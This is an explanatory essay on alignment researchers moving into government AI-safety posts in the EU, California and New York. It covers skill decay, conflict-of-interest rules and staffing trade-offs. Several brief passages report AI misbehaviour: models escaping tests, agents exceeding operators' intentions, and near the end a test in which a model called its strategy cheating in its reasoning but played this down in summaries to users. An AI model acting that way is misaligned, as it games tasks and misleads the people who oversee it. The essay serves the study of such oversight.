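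A technically sound case could still fail in court. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute its scope. This is probably because the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market. A specialist could help by establishing how closely the escaped model resembled one customers were already using.

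### Michael Chen's move to California

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) placed two AI Science Advisors in state agencies in June 2026 (CCST, 2026). CCST, which also runs the policy fellowship in the state legislature, employs the advisors and lends them to the agencies under a written agreement. Its announcement did not include their pay or the length of their posts.

Michael Chen had already moved some way from technical research towards policy when he joined the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. He had done alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, on learning human preferences for language models. He then worked on AI governance at the evaluator METR, where he advised leading developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, assisted with outside evaluations and helped compile a catalogue of incidents in which AI agents had exceeded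 their operators' intentions.

Chen's new work closely resembles part of his old work. At METR he helped review a developer's report on the risk that its AI agents would commit sabotage. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Chen expects to review such assessments with developers. The main difference is that METR depended on the developers' cooperation, while the state has a legal right to these reports.

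Chen also advises on cyber defence, helps to prepare the state's plans for AI emergencies, and coordinates with other agencies and outside researchers. He reports to Matthew Sage, who commands the state's cyber security centre. The announced duties do not include experiments, and SB 53 does not give the office access to the models. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law. The post is advisory, but few people without experience of evaluations could do it well.

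Chen gained useful experience from METR's work with developers, but he may also review companies he has advised as a result. CCST argues that it ensures an independent scientific perspective by employing the advisers itself. This protects them somewhat from pressure inside the agency, but it doesn't address their earlier ties to developers. The state could address Chen's by publishing a list of the companies he has advised and having someone else check his reviews of their reports.

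The other adviser, Justin Norman, works at the Department of Technology. He is an AI engineer with more than 20 years of experience in government and industry, and his doctoral research was on evaluating generative AI and detecting deepfakes. He contributes to the recommendations the legislature receives on whether the definitions and thresholds in California's AI safety laws still make sense. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model partly by the amount of computing used to train it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover them unless the legislature changes the threshold.

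Each agency has only one such adviser. If Chen left, the Office of Emergency Services could lose most of its knowledge of model evaluations, and a serious incident might happen before CCST found a replacement.

### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a guide to state AI laws by Braidwood (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A team in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, will read what the companies file.

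The state does not appear to have published the size of this team by late 2026. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), a job advertisement from August, describes a deputy director who leads the team and an assistant director who manages "AI experts" and policy staff, but it doesn't give the number of experts. The department also advertised for an assistant director of operations. Applications for the policy post closed in mid-September, leaving about three and a half months to hire someone before the law took effect.

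The policy post paid between $127,507 and $160,911, more than most of the European range. It required a bachelor's degree and ten years of relevant experience, including three in AI, although a doctorate could replace seven of the ten. The department does not sponsor visas, and it can dismiss the assistant director at any time. An alignment researcher would probably prefer to be one of the experts, because the assistant director reviews reports, makes recommendations and manages people.

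### How much research each job allows

The first row of the table is a guess based on the duties that the employers advertise.

| | European AI Office | California's advisers | New York's assistant director for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for experiments | Half the week or more for evaluators; much less for investigators | Almost none, though most of the work needs technical knowledge | Almost none |
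| Access to models | Up to the access that the company's own staff have, if the Commission demands it | Developers' reports only | Developers' reports only |
| Computing power | Can include the company's own infrastructure | None announced | None advertised |
| Publishing | Staff must notify the Commission before they publish on EU work; business secrets stay confidential | State law keeps developers' reports out of public records | No rules in the advertisement |
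| Outside ties | Staff need permission for outside work and must avoid conflicts of interest | Chen continues a part-time doctorate at Oxford | No rules in the advertisement |

Chen's doctorate is a sensible precaution for someone in an advisory post because it gives him a reason to keep doing research and colleagues to do it with. An evaluator at the Office may run excellent experiments on a company's unreleased model and never be able to publish them. She could agree with her manager in advance to develop some of her methods on open-weight models, so that some of her results contain no company secrets.

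### Too few specialists, and reliance on outsiders

The Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, so its safety unit has little more than one person per company. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the Office's safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

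AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These may be the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027, since recruitment for those posts was open at the time. If so, most of the new staff will arrive well after enforcement began.

The Office can make up for some of the shortage by choosing its cases carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that helped write an open letter to the Commission, wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes her prediction that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Her advice makes sense for catastrophic risks, because most of the 30 companies probably do not make models that could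 cause a catastrophe, though somebody still has to notice when a smaller developer catches up.

The Office also uses outside expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of AI agents. The Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to a dangerous model. Under EU rules, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel.

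Outside experts bring skills that the Office cannot hire quickly, but Christoph points out that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models independently. Many qualified people have probably worked for or advised a developer. Before the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider her contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared owners, staff or resources. She has to declare her interests and protect the secrets of the company whose model she evaluates, and that company can object to her appointment.

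These are reasonable safeguards, but they leave a lot to the Commission's judgement. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude her, and the Commission may be tempted to overlook it if nobody else can do the work. Like any government body that relies on outside auditors, it also needs its own specialists who can check their work.

### Staying on good terms with the companies

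The Office's preference for dialogue has some advantages. Companies may disclose problems sooner to officials they know, and engineers can settle in an hour's conversation what might take weeks in writing. However, specialists who meet the same safety teams every month may come to sympathise with them and hope to work for them later. Christoph warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

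The Office has some protection against this. Its staff must follow conflict-of-interest rules, and they investigate in teams that include lawyers and policy staff, so no single specialist decides how to treat a company. Its Whistleblower Tool lets people who work with AI companies report violations securely, which gives the Office information the companies have not chosen to provide. A specialist can protect her judgement by writing down, before each meeting, what evidence would satisfy her. If she leaves the meeting satisfied without having seen that evidence, she should ask a colleague who was not there to review the case.

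## Keeping technical skills in government and returning to research

An alignment researcher who spends two years reading companies' safety documents in Brussels or Sacramento may struggle to run experiments afterwards. One possible reason is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, she now makes mistakes in training code that she used to write fluently. Another is skill obsolescence, in which she keeps her skills but they lose value because researchers now use different methods. Practicing on old problems prevents decay, but she needs contact with new work to prevent obsolescence.

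Nobody appears to have measured whether alignment researchers who joined a government kept their technical skills or returned to research. The available evidence comes from psychological studies of unused skills, economic studies of technical careers, and the histories of a few people.

### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies of 8,719 people. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test immediately, and took it again after a period without practice. Scores fell by about 0.1 standard deviations if the gap was less than a day, and by about 1.4 if it was more than a year.

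A fall of 1.4 standard deviations means that after a year away, the average person did worse than about 92% of the group had done at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues describe this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which sounds like a loss of about 8%, but the statistic does not measure percentage loss.

The exact figure is uncertain because only three of the results, from 275 people, concerned gaps of more than a year. Average losses were also larger after gaps of one to seven days (about 1.0 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because the studies of short and long gaps used different tasks. A later analysis of 111 results on work-related training found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear link to the length of the gap.

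Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. It fell by 1.00 on tests of accuracy and 0.32 on tests of speed. Research is mostly cognitive, and a wrong result usually does more harm than a slow one, so these comparisons suggest that research skills are among those that fade faster.

The comparison with research is loose, however. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, and most participants had probably practised for hours or days, while an alignment researcher has practised for years. Arthur and colleagues also excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap. An adviser who spends her days looking for flaws in companies' evaluations is rehearsing part of her old job, so she should lose less skill than people who did not rehearse.

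*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger review, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but it covers only skills that involve movement. It estimates that people lose half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months without practice on tests of accuracy, and after about 13 months on tests of speed. It is hard to believe that a researcher with a decade of experience would lose research skill at the faster rate, since halving every 6.5 months would leave about 8% of it after two years.

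*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain, and attributes this to weaknesses in the design, measurement and analysis of studies. The studies support the claim that unused skills fade and that skills for complex, error-prone work fade faster, but they do not show how quickly AI research skills fade.

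### How quickly the field moves on

John McDowell's *Obsolescence of Knowledge and Career Publication Profiles* (1982) compared academic fields and concluded that interrupting a career sets scholars back more in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly, such as physics, than in fields where it lasts, such as English or history. McDowell judged how quickly knowledge goes out of date partly from the age of the works scholars cite.

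Machine learning researchers mostly cite recent papers, so by this measure a break would set them back a great deal. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because most papers in a fast-growing field are recent even if older ones are still useful. McDowell also studied academics who mainly produced publications, while a company may care more about whether a returning researcher can get a large experiment to work.

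*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), by David Deming and Kadeem Noray, covers technical jobs outside universities. It uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how much the skills employers asked for changed in each occupation, and finds that they changed especially fast in technical ones. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large pay advantage, but it shrank quickly as they gained experience, and many moved into occupations where skills changed more slowly.

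Most of these graduates had not taken a break from work. So a researcher may blame her time in government for her outdated skills, but they would have become partly outdated at a company too, although she would have had more chances there to learn new methods as they arrived. The study measures pay and job requirements in broad occupations, so we can learn little from it about a specialty of several hundred people.

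According to *Reflections on AISI*, when the UK institute began to study AI control in 2024, no developer had put control safeguards in place, so researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running monitors on their own systems. A researcher who left the field in 2024 and returned in 2026 would find real defences to test and unfamiliar software, but the basic method of having one team attack what another team defends would still be useful.

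General ideas can last longer than that. In an interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed about an experiment from around 2022 with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Although the model and its software are long out of date, Irving still cites the result as a reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, and that lesson may well still hold.

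Forecasts of AI progress go out of date faster. Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that two developments in the previous two months had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could progress, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a blog commentary. One was how well AI systems had begun to do research tasks in mathematics and computer science. If a leading researcher can change his view that much in two months, a former researcher who advises a minister from memory may be giving bad advice within a year.

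### A simple model of what remains

The model below is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its values for AI researchers. K(t) is the share of her original research skill that a person still has after t years in a government post:

K(t) = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/h)

Here s is the share of her time spent on research, and h is the half-life in years of unused skill. The assumption is that research fully preserves a share s of her skill, while the rest halves every h years. The table gives the results after two years.

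| Time spent on research | Half-life of 2 years | Half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Someone in a research post keeps at least nine-tenths of her skill whether its half-life is two years or five, so she does not need to know the true figure. It matters a lot for someone in an advisory post, who may lose half of her skill if the half-life is two years and a quarter if it is five. A one-year fellowship without any research would leave her with 71% of her skill at the shorter half-life and 87% at the longer one.

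The half-life can include obsolescence as well as decay. If lack of practice alone would halve the value of her skill in five years, and changes in the field alone would halve it in three, together they would halve it in just under two. The two-year column is therefore not unreasonably pessimistic, even for someone with a good memory.

The model treats research skill as one thing, although a person may forget the details of a software library in months and remember how to design a controlled experiment for decades. In the long run, it leaves someone who does research one day a week with 20% of her skill, which is surely too low, since a surgeon who operates once a week does not lose four-fifths of her ability. The model also omits relearning, which usually takes much less time than learning from scratch.

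It compares the researcher with her own past self, but an employer will compare her with other applicants. If her former colleagues have become 30% better in two years and she has kept 90% of her old skill, she is at about 70% of their level.

The model also leaves out what she learns in government. Irving told Reed that the UK institute gave him a closeness to national security, policy, and other governments that OpenAI and DeepMind had not. Officials abroad paid more attention to research by nonprofits such as METR when the institute presented it alongside its own. A returning researcher who knows which evidence persuades officials could be very valuable to an organisation that tests models or writes safety cases, though probably less so to a group that proves theorems.

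### Geoffrey Irving's research in government

Irving had changed subjects several times before he joined the UK institute. LawZero's short biography of Geoffrey Irving lists work on computer graphics and physics at Pixar and elsewhere, and on automated theorem proving at Google Brain, all before he turned to alignment. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published *AI safety via debate*, which proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that a person can judge an argument about a question they couldn't answer alone.

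He continued this work in government. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues, sets out what a company would have to show before claiming that an AI system trained through debate would not sabotage the company's own research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which he wrote with two researchers from outside the institute, addresses a weakness in the original proposal. A dishonest debater could sometimes make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need an impractical amount of computing to find the flaw. He and his co-authors designed a form of debate that avoids this under certain mathematical assumptions.

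This is good evidence that a person can do serious alignment research while working for a government. It is weaker evidence about his practical skills, because an author list does not show who did what, and a chief scientist may contribute ideas without writing code. Theory is also unusually easy to continue in government because it needs little computing power and no company's permission.

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He changed his mind while at the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls his earlier view "a bad take" and says that independent researchers can do much more than he had realised. He had an interest in saying so, since he was recruiting for the institute and about to found an independent organisation, but his publications support the claim.

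Irving makes an exception for research that needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the most capable models. Such research is easiest to do inside an AI company, so a researcher who specialises in it has more to lose from a government post than he did.

The job changed what he worked on. At first about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end about 20% concerned alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. A researcher who wants to be the world's expert on one narrow problem might resent such varied work, but it was useful preparation for him because he later ran an organisation with many research projects.

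That organisation is Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit originally called Sequent. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, grow to 40 to 80 staff within two years, and raise an initial $100–150 million. Irving was leaving the institute for family reasons, so his departure does not suggest he thought government had harmed his research.

### Paul Christiano's research and his place on OpenAI's board

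Christiano had a long research record when he joined the US institute in April 2024. At least two more of his papers with colleagues from the Alignment Research Center, including *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), appeared within about six months of his move. He and his colleagues had probably done much of that work before he left the center. He seems to have published little or no comparable research during the rest of his time at the institute.

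Christiano may have done a lot of research that the public cannot see. The US and UK institutes published joint reports on their tests of new models in late 2024 without naming individual authors. The publication halt of June 2026 has probably hidden more. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, had the impression that Christiano also largely stopped commenting on the forum when he joined the government, which fits the rest of the record. He may have kept his technical skills, but outsiders had much less evidence of this than they had for Irving.

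In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and became a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought he could help reduce that risk from inside.

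Sources disagree on whether he kept his government job. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in its announcement that he "is" a senior technical adviser at the US institute and that he would stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had "served" in the role. Financial News (2026) reported that he had left the institute but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The day after he joined the board, Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, described him as a technology adviser to the US government.

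The Foundation's account is the most reliable of these, because a promise to avoid certain government work would make no sense if he had no government work left. So he was probably still an adviser in September, though no longer head of AI safety. His position in November is less clear. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center, listed the US institute among his former employers, and noted that he was speaking as a private citizen. None of the interview's nine chapter headings mentions his own government work. He may have given up the advisory role by then, or Patel may have mentioned only his main jobs.

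The conditions attached to the role matter more than its title. The US institute had hired Christiano to design and run tests of frontier models, but from September he could not take part in any such test. The government could still consult him on general questions.

### Researchers without famous names

The careers of Irving and Christiano are weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher can expect. Both were leaders in the field before they joined a government, and both went on to run organisations they had helped to found, so neither had to persuade a sceptical employer that he could still do research.

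Some of their less senior colleagues also returned to research. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case on debate, and Alex Holness-Tofts, both from the UK institute's alignment team, joined Irving as founding members of Resolution, and more researchers from the team followed. They had held research posts in government and continued similar work at Resolution, often with the same colleagues. This suggests that a government research post need not interrupt a research career, even for someone without Irving's reputation, although these researchers had the advantage that their former boss was hiring.

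Others stayed in government, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who moved to Brussels. Some of those who left had worked in policy. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped found the UK institute, left after two years in the civil service. His case shows that even a founder can leave quickly, but it doesn't show what happens to experimental skills, because his job didn't involve experiments.

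There appears to be no public record of an alignment researcher who spent two or more years in an advisory post, did no research, and then went back to running experiments full-time. Such a case would be the most useful evidence on whether researchers can return. The absence is partly because few people have had time to do this and because anyone who tried and failed would have little reason to announce it. The physicist Laura Berzak Hopkins returned to a laboratory after working in Congress, which shows that it is possible in another science.

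Junior researchers face an additional risk. Resolution says it does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and other small organisations may have the same policy. Someone who enters government straight after a doctorate and spends two years writing briefings could return too senior for a training programme but too inexperienced to work alone. She also lacks an established researcher's long record, so she should be more reluctant to take a post that involves no experiments.

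### Coding agents change which skills to protect

A few years ago, programming was probably the skill that a researcher in an advisory post had most reason to fear losing. AI agents can now do much of this work. Irving told Reed that the models of June 2026 were "incredibly good at software engineering", and Resolution's plans depend on agents running many of its experiments. A researcher who has forgotten how to write a data loader can ask an agent for one, so losing programming skills matters much less than it would have in 2023.

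Agents are less reliable at deciding what to study and at noticing when a result is wrong. Suppose an agent reports that a new monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts. A good researcher would ask whether the agent had tuned the monitor on any of those attempts, whether the attempts were realistic, and how often the monitor raised false alarms. Researchers learn to ask these questions by making such mistakes or watching others make them. Resolution's founders think current models lack this judgement, at least compared with the best human researchers.

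The psychological evidence gives no reason to think that judgement lasts forever. Finding an error in an experiment is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, and people in the 1998 review lost the most skill on tasks of that kind. A researcher should therefore practise checking results, which she can do in many advisory posts because companies' safety documents contain many results that need checking.

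She also needs a new skill, directing agents well. Irving describes a "massive learning curve" in applying models to any particular kind of work, and says he is still getting better at it. The UK institute already requires applicants to show that they can supervise agents. This skill can become obsolete quickly because each generation of models has different strengths, but she can practise it without a laboratory. An adviser can learn a good deal by using agents to analyse public data at work, if her department's security rules allow it. If they don't, she will have to practise at home with her own account and no official information.

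Agents also make part-time research more practical. If an agent can write code in an afternoon that used to take a week, one free day a week may be enough to complete a small study. In the model, the same value of s now produces more research. But a part-time researcher has less time to check the agent's work, so she should choose questions where errors are easy to detect.

All of this could change again soon if AI research is automated. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that full automation might take from several months to several years. At the early end of that range, a researcher who left for a two-year post might return to find that human researchers mainly supervise automated ones, or that very few research jobs remain for humans. Staying at a company would not protect her from this. The possibility does weaken the case for accepting a bad job now to preserve a particular technical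 skill for 2029.

### How to keep research skills in a government job

Protected research time is probably the most important measure, but only if the agency enforces it, because urgent requests from ministers will otherwise fill the time. A researcher should ask for a fixed day each week or a block of several weeks each year, and ask who can cancel it. In the model, if the half-life is two years, raising research time from nothing to 20% increases the share of her technical skill she keeps after two years from 0.50 to 0.60. That is a modest gain for a fifth of her working time, which the agency also loses. The real benefit may be larger, since a small amount of practice probably preserves more skill than the model assumes.

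She should use the time to complete whole projects, however small. In laboratory experiments in the 1960s, people who had trained for a few days on a tracking task retained it better if they rehearsed the whole task than if they rehearsed only parts of it or didn't rehearse at all. For people who had trained for ten days, rehearsal made no difference, which suggests that well-practised skills need less maintenance. Tracking a moving target is very different from research, so this is only weak evidence. But a researcher who takes one small study from question to written result will practise using her judgement at every stage, which she can't do by reading papers.

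Access to unreleased models matters most for people who study the most capable models. An adviser without that access can still work with open-weight models. She will learn less about the newest systems, but most of the experimental skills are the same.

Publishing adds to researchers' public record and exposes their work to criticism from people who know the subject, which is one of the best ways to find out that their methods are out of date. Researchers whose agency restricts publication should ask whether they can release their tools, describe their methods without the results, or review papers for conferences. If none of these is allowed, they will probably need a reference from someone who can describe their work in general terms.

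A joint appointment gives a researcher colleagues who will notice if she falls behind. An unpaid university affiliation might give her much the same benefit as Michael Chen's part-time doctorate with less effort, as long as she attends the group's meetings and works on a project with someone there. She will need clear rules about conflicts of interest, particularly if an AI company funds the group.

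A fixed return date is easiest to arrange for researchers on loan from a university or nonprofit. It limits how long their technical skills can decay and spares them a job search with an out-of-date publication list. A guaranteed job doesn't ensure that they will do it well, so a sensible employer would also promise them a few months without teaching or management to learn the current tools. The agency may dislike fixed dates because it has to replace researchers on schedule, but it can at least plan for that.

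No study appears to have tested any of these measures directly on AI researchers. If a researcher can negotiate only one, protected time to work with a collaborator outside government seems the best choice, because the collaborator can keep the project going when the researcher cannot.

### Rules on the next job

Governments restrict what former officials can do next, mainly so that companies cannot buy influence or inside information. These rules rarely stop anyone from returning to research.

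In the United States, federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, in which they took a substantial part. A two-year ban covers matters that were under their responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence its decisions. An evaluator could therefore leave the US institute and immediately start research at OpenAI, but she could not then argue to the institute on OpenAI's behalf about a test of its model that she had helped to run.

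Even before leaving government, an official who starts discussing a job with a company generally has to stop working on matters that affect it. An evaluator who talks to three developers at once might have little left to do. It is better to tell the ethics office early and hold these conversations close together near the end of the post.

The Business Appointment Rules apply to senior British civil servants for two years after they leave and to others normally for one year. Junior staff need approval only in some cases, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer or saw confidential information about its competitors. A researcher who had tested models from several companies would usually need approval. The department can approve the job, impose a waiting period, or limit the work she does. Critics have long complained that the rules are hard to enforce once somebody has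 left.

EU officials must notify their institution of any job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. These rules matter for the European AI Office's staff because a company under investigation is an obvious employer for someone who understands the investigation.

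Confidentiality duties last longer than any of these periods. A researcher who has seen how Google tests its models cannot use that knowledge at Anthropic, and she may find it hard to forget. Her new employer could ask her to work on something unrelated for the first year. This protects both companies, but it may keep her away from the subject she knows best.

Christiano's board seat is a different problem because he apparently served a company and the government at the same time. American law treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors, so he could not take part in government decisions that would affect OpenAI's finances. His promise to avoid all model evaluations goes further and is sensible, since a harsh report on a competitor could help OpenAI. Some concerns remain. Financial News notes suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation,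 and another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself, to act with less integrity. Neither objection shows that Christiano did anything improper, but officials at the agency might find it harder to criticise OpenAI if they hope for a similar offer.

### What the agency loses when people leave

A government that employs researchers for short periods loses much of each post's time to vacancies and training. Suppose a new evaluator needs four months to learn the job and the post stays empty for four months after she leaves. If she stays for two years, the agency gets 20 productive months out of every 28, or 71%. If she stays for four, it gets 44 out of 52, or 85%. These figures are invented, but slow hiring and security clearance can easily leave a post empty for more than four months.

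When researchers leave, they also take knowledge that nobody wrote down. An experienced evaluator remembers which test gave strange results on an earlier model, which engineer at a company answers questions frankly, and why the team abandoned a method that looks promising on paper. A successor who doesn't know this history may try the same method again.

The damage is greater when colleagues leave together. The UK institute lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team to the same new nonprofit within a short time. That team had run the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme, which had grown to £30 million. The institute lost people who knew why it had chosen each project and what it expected from the grants, and new staff cannot learn all of this from the files.

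Irving will continue to advise the institute after leaving, according to *Reflections on AISI*. This takes little effort and is useful, since he can explain old decisions and recommend candidates. But if his organisation, Resolution, ever applied for one of the institute's grants, he would have a conflict of interest and should have no part in the decision.

Some turnover is good for an agency. People who arrive from a company or university bring methods that the existing staff have not used, which is the simplest way to keep the agency's work up to date. An agency that kept the same 30 evaluators for ten years would have excellent records and contacts, but it might be testing new models with ten-year-old methods. The best arrangement is probably a permanent core of staff who keep the records, maintain the software and know the companies, alongside researchers who come for two to four years.

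The core staff need research time even more than the visitors do, because they have no planned return to research to force them to keep up. An agency could let each of them spend several months every few years with an outside research group. It could also hire each visitor's replacement a month before the visitor leaves, so that the two can work together. That costs one extra month's salary, roughly £7,500 for a typical recruit to the UK institute's Model Transparency team, and could easily save the replacement several months of rediscovering what the visitor knew.

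## Judging the effect on research and policy capacity

An agency that hires an alignment researcher gains her work, and her previous employer loses it. Both effects are usually smaller than they look, because her old employer may replace her and the agency might have hired somebody else. To judge whether the gain exceeds the loss, a funder has to estimate what would have happened in both jobs if she hadn't moved.

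### The job she leaves and the job she takes

If an alignment researcher takes a government or policy post and her employer replaces her with someone from another alignment group, that group now has the vacancy and the field is still one person short. The field gets a person back only if the chain of moves ends with a group hiring someone new to the field, such as a physicist, rather than leaving a post empty.

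How often that happens depends on what limits the size of the field. If groups turn away good newcomers for lack of money, her former salary can pay for one of them. If they lack experienced people to supervise newcomers, her departure may even reduce the number they can take on.

The agency's alternatives matter just as much. A researcher adds little by accepting a post if the runner-up was an equally good evaluator, but a lot if the runner-up was a generalist or the post would have stayed empty. For example, Chris Fall, who replaced Collin Burns as director of the US institute, knew much less about frontier AI. But directors are political appointments, so this is weak evidence about who the runner-up would be for an ordinary research post.

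A funder can find out some of this by asking both employers. A year after the move, the old employer can say who does the researcher's work now and where that person came from. The agency probably won't name its other candidates, but it may say whether it would have hired one of them if the researcher had turned down the job.

### A calculation for 20 researchers

Suppose N researchers move into government. Let r be the share of their old jobs that people from outside the field end up filling, s the share of their time that they still spend on research, and g how productive that time is compared with before. Let c be the share of their policy work that no equally technical person would have done without them. Then:

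research lost = N × [(1 − r) − s × g]

policy work gained = N × (1 − s) × c

In this example, 20 researchers move to government posts. Half of their old jobs are refilled from outside the field (r = 0.5), their research time is 80% as productive as before (g = 0.8), and half of their policy work is additional (c = 0.5). If they take research posts and spend 60% of their time on research, the field loses the equivalent of 10 full-time researchers and gets back 9.6, a net loss of 0.4. They also do the policy work of 8 full-time staff, of which 4 are additional. If they take advisory posts and spend 10% of their time on research, the field loses the equivalent of 8.4 full-time researchers and government gains the equivalent of 9 full-time policy staff.

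All of these values are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. The table's first column gives the value of r for the research columns and of c for the policy columns.

| Value of r or c | Research lost, research posts | Research lost, advisory posts | Policy staff gained, research posts | Policy staff gained, advisory posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
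| 0.8 | −5.6 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 14.4 |

If newcomers fill 80% of the old jobs, 20 moves into research posts increase the total amount of alignment research, because the movers continue most of their work while newcomers do their old jobs. A negative loss represents this gain.

A year of research and a year of policy work may differ in value, so subtracting 8.4 from 9 doesn't show whether advisory posts add more than they remove. The value of each also changes with the amount, since an office's first technical adviser probably matters more than its tenth.

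The calculation can show how valuable policy work would have to be to justify these moves. With the middle values, moving 20 people into advisory posts is worthwhile if a year of policy work is worth at least 0.93 years of research. Choosing advisory posts over research posts is harder to justify, because it loses 8 more researchers and gains only 5 more policy staff. A funder should prefer advisory posts only if a year of policy work is worth more than 1.6 years of research. That figure is g divided by c, so it doesn't depend on how many of the old jobs newcomers fill. It falls to 1 if c is 0.8 and rises to 4 if c is 0.2.

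One weakness of the calculation is that it treats newcomers as being as productive as the people they replace. If newcomers fill half of the jobs but do only 40% as much useful work at first, r is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and 20 moves into advisory posts reduce research capacity by the equivalent of 14.4 researchers instead of 8.4.

The calculation also overstates the loss by leaving out who would otherwise have filled the posts. If half of the government posts would have gone to equally technical people who also work in alignment, the field would have lost those people instead, and the additional loss from advisory posts would be about 4.2 researchers. The calculation also leaves out any skill the movers lose by the time they return, and it counts an evaluation as research even when officials use the result to make a decision.

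### Whose findings appear in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers often include findings from outside testers, so the cards give some evidence of what government evaluators contribute.

In April 2026 the two institutes looked evenly matched. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the US institute tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, and the UK institute tested its cyber abilities and safeguards. Both received a version that refused fewer requests, which helps testers find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

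The card gives more detail about the British results, including margins of error. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 could solve 90.5% of its expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The US institute saw no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security. It tested these in "hypothetical" scenarios that the card doesn't describe, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were.

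Three months later the difference was much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has four sections on the UK institute's findings and none on the US institute's. The four sections cover cyber abilities, alignment, safeguards and monitorability (how easily an overseer can detect bad behaviour).

Some of the British findings depended on people who understood alignment. To study monitorability, the UK institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out when summarising its work for the user. In a separate test, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. A company could use this result when deciding whether to keep its models' reasoning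 readable.

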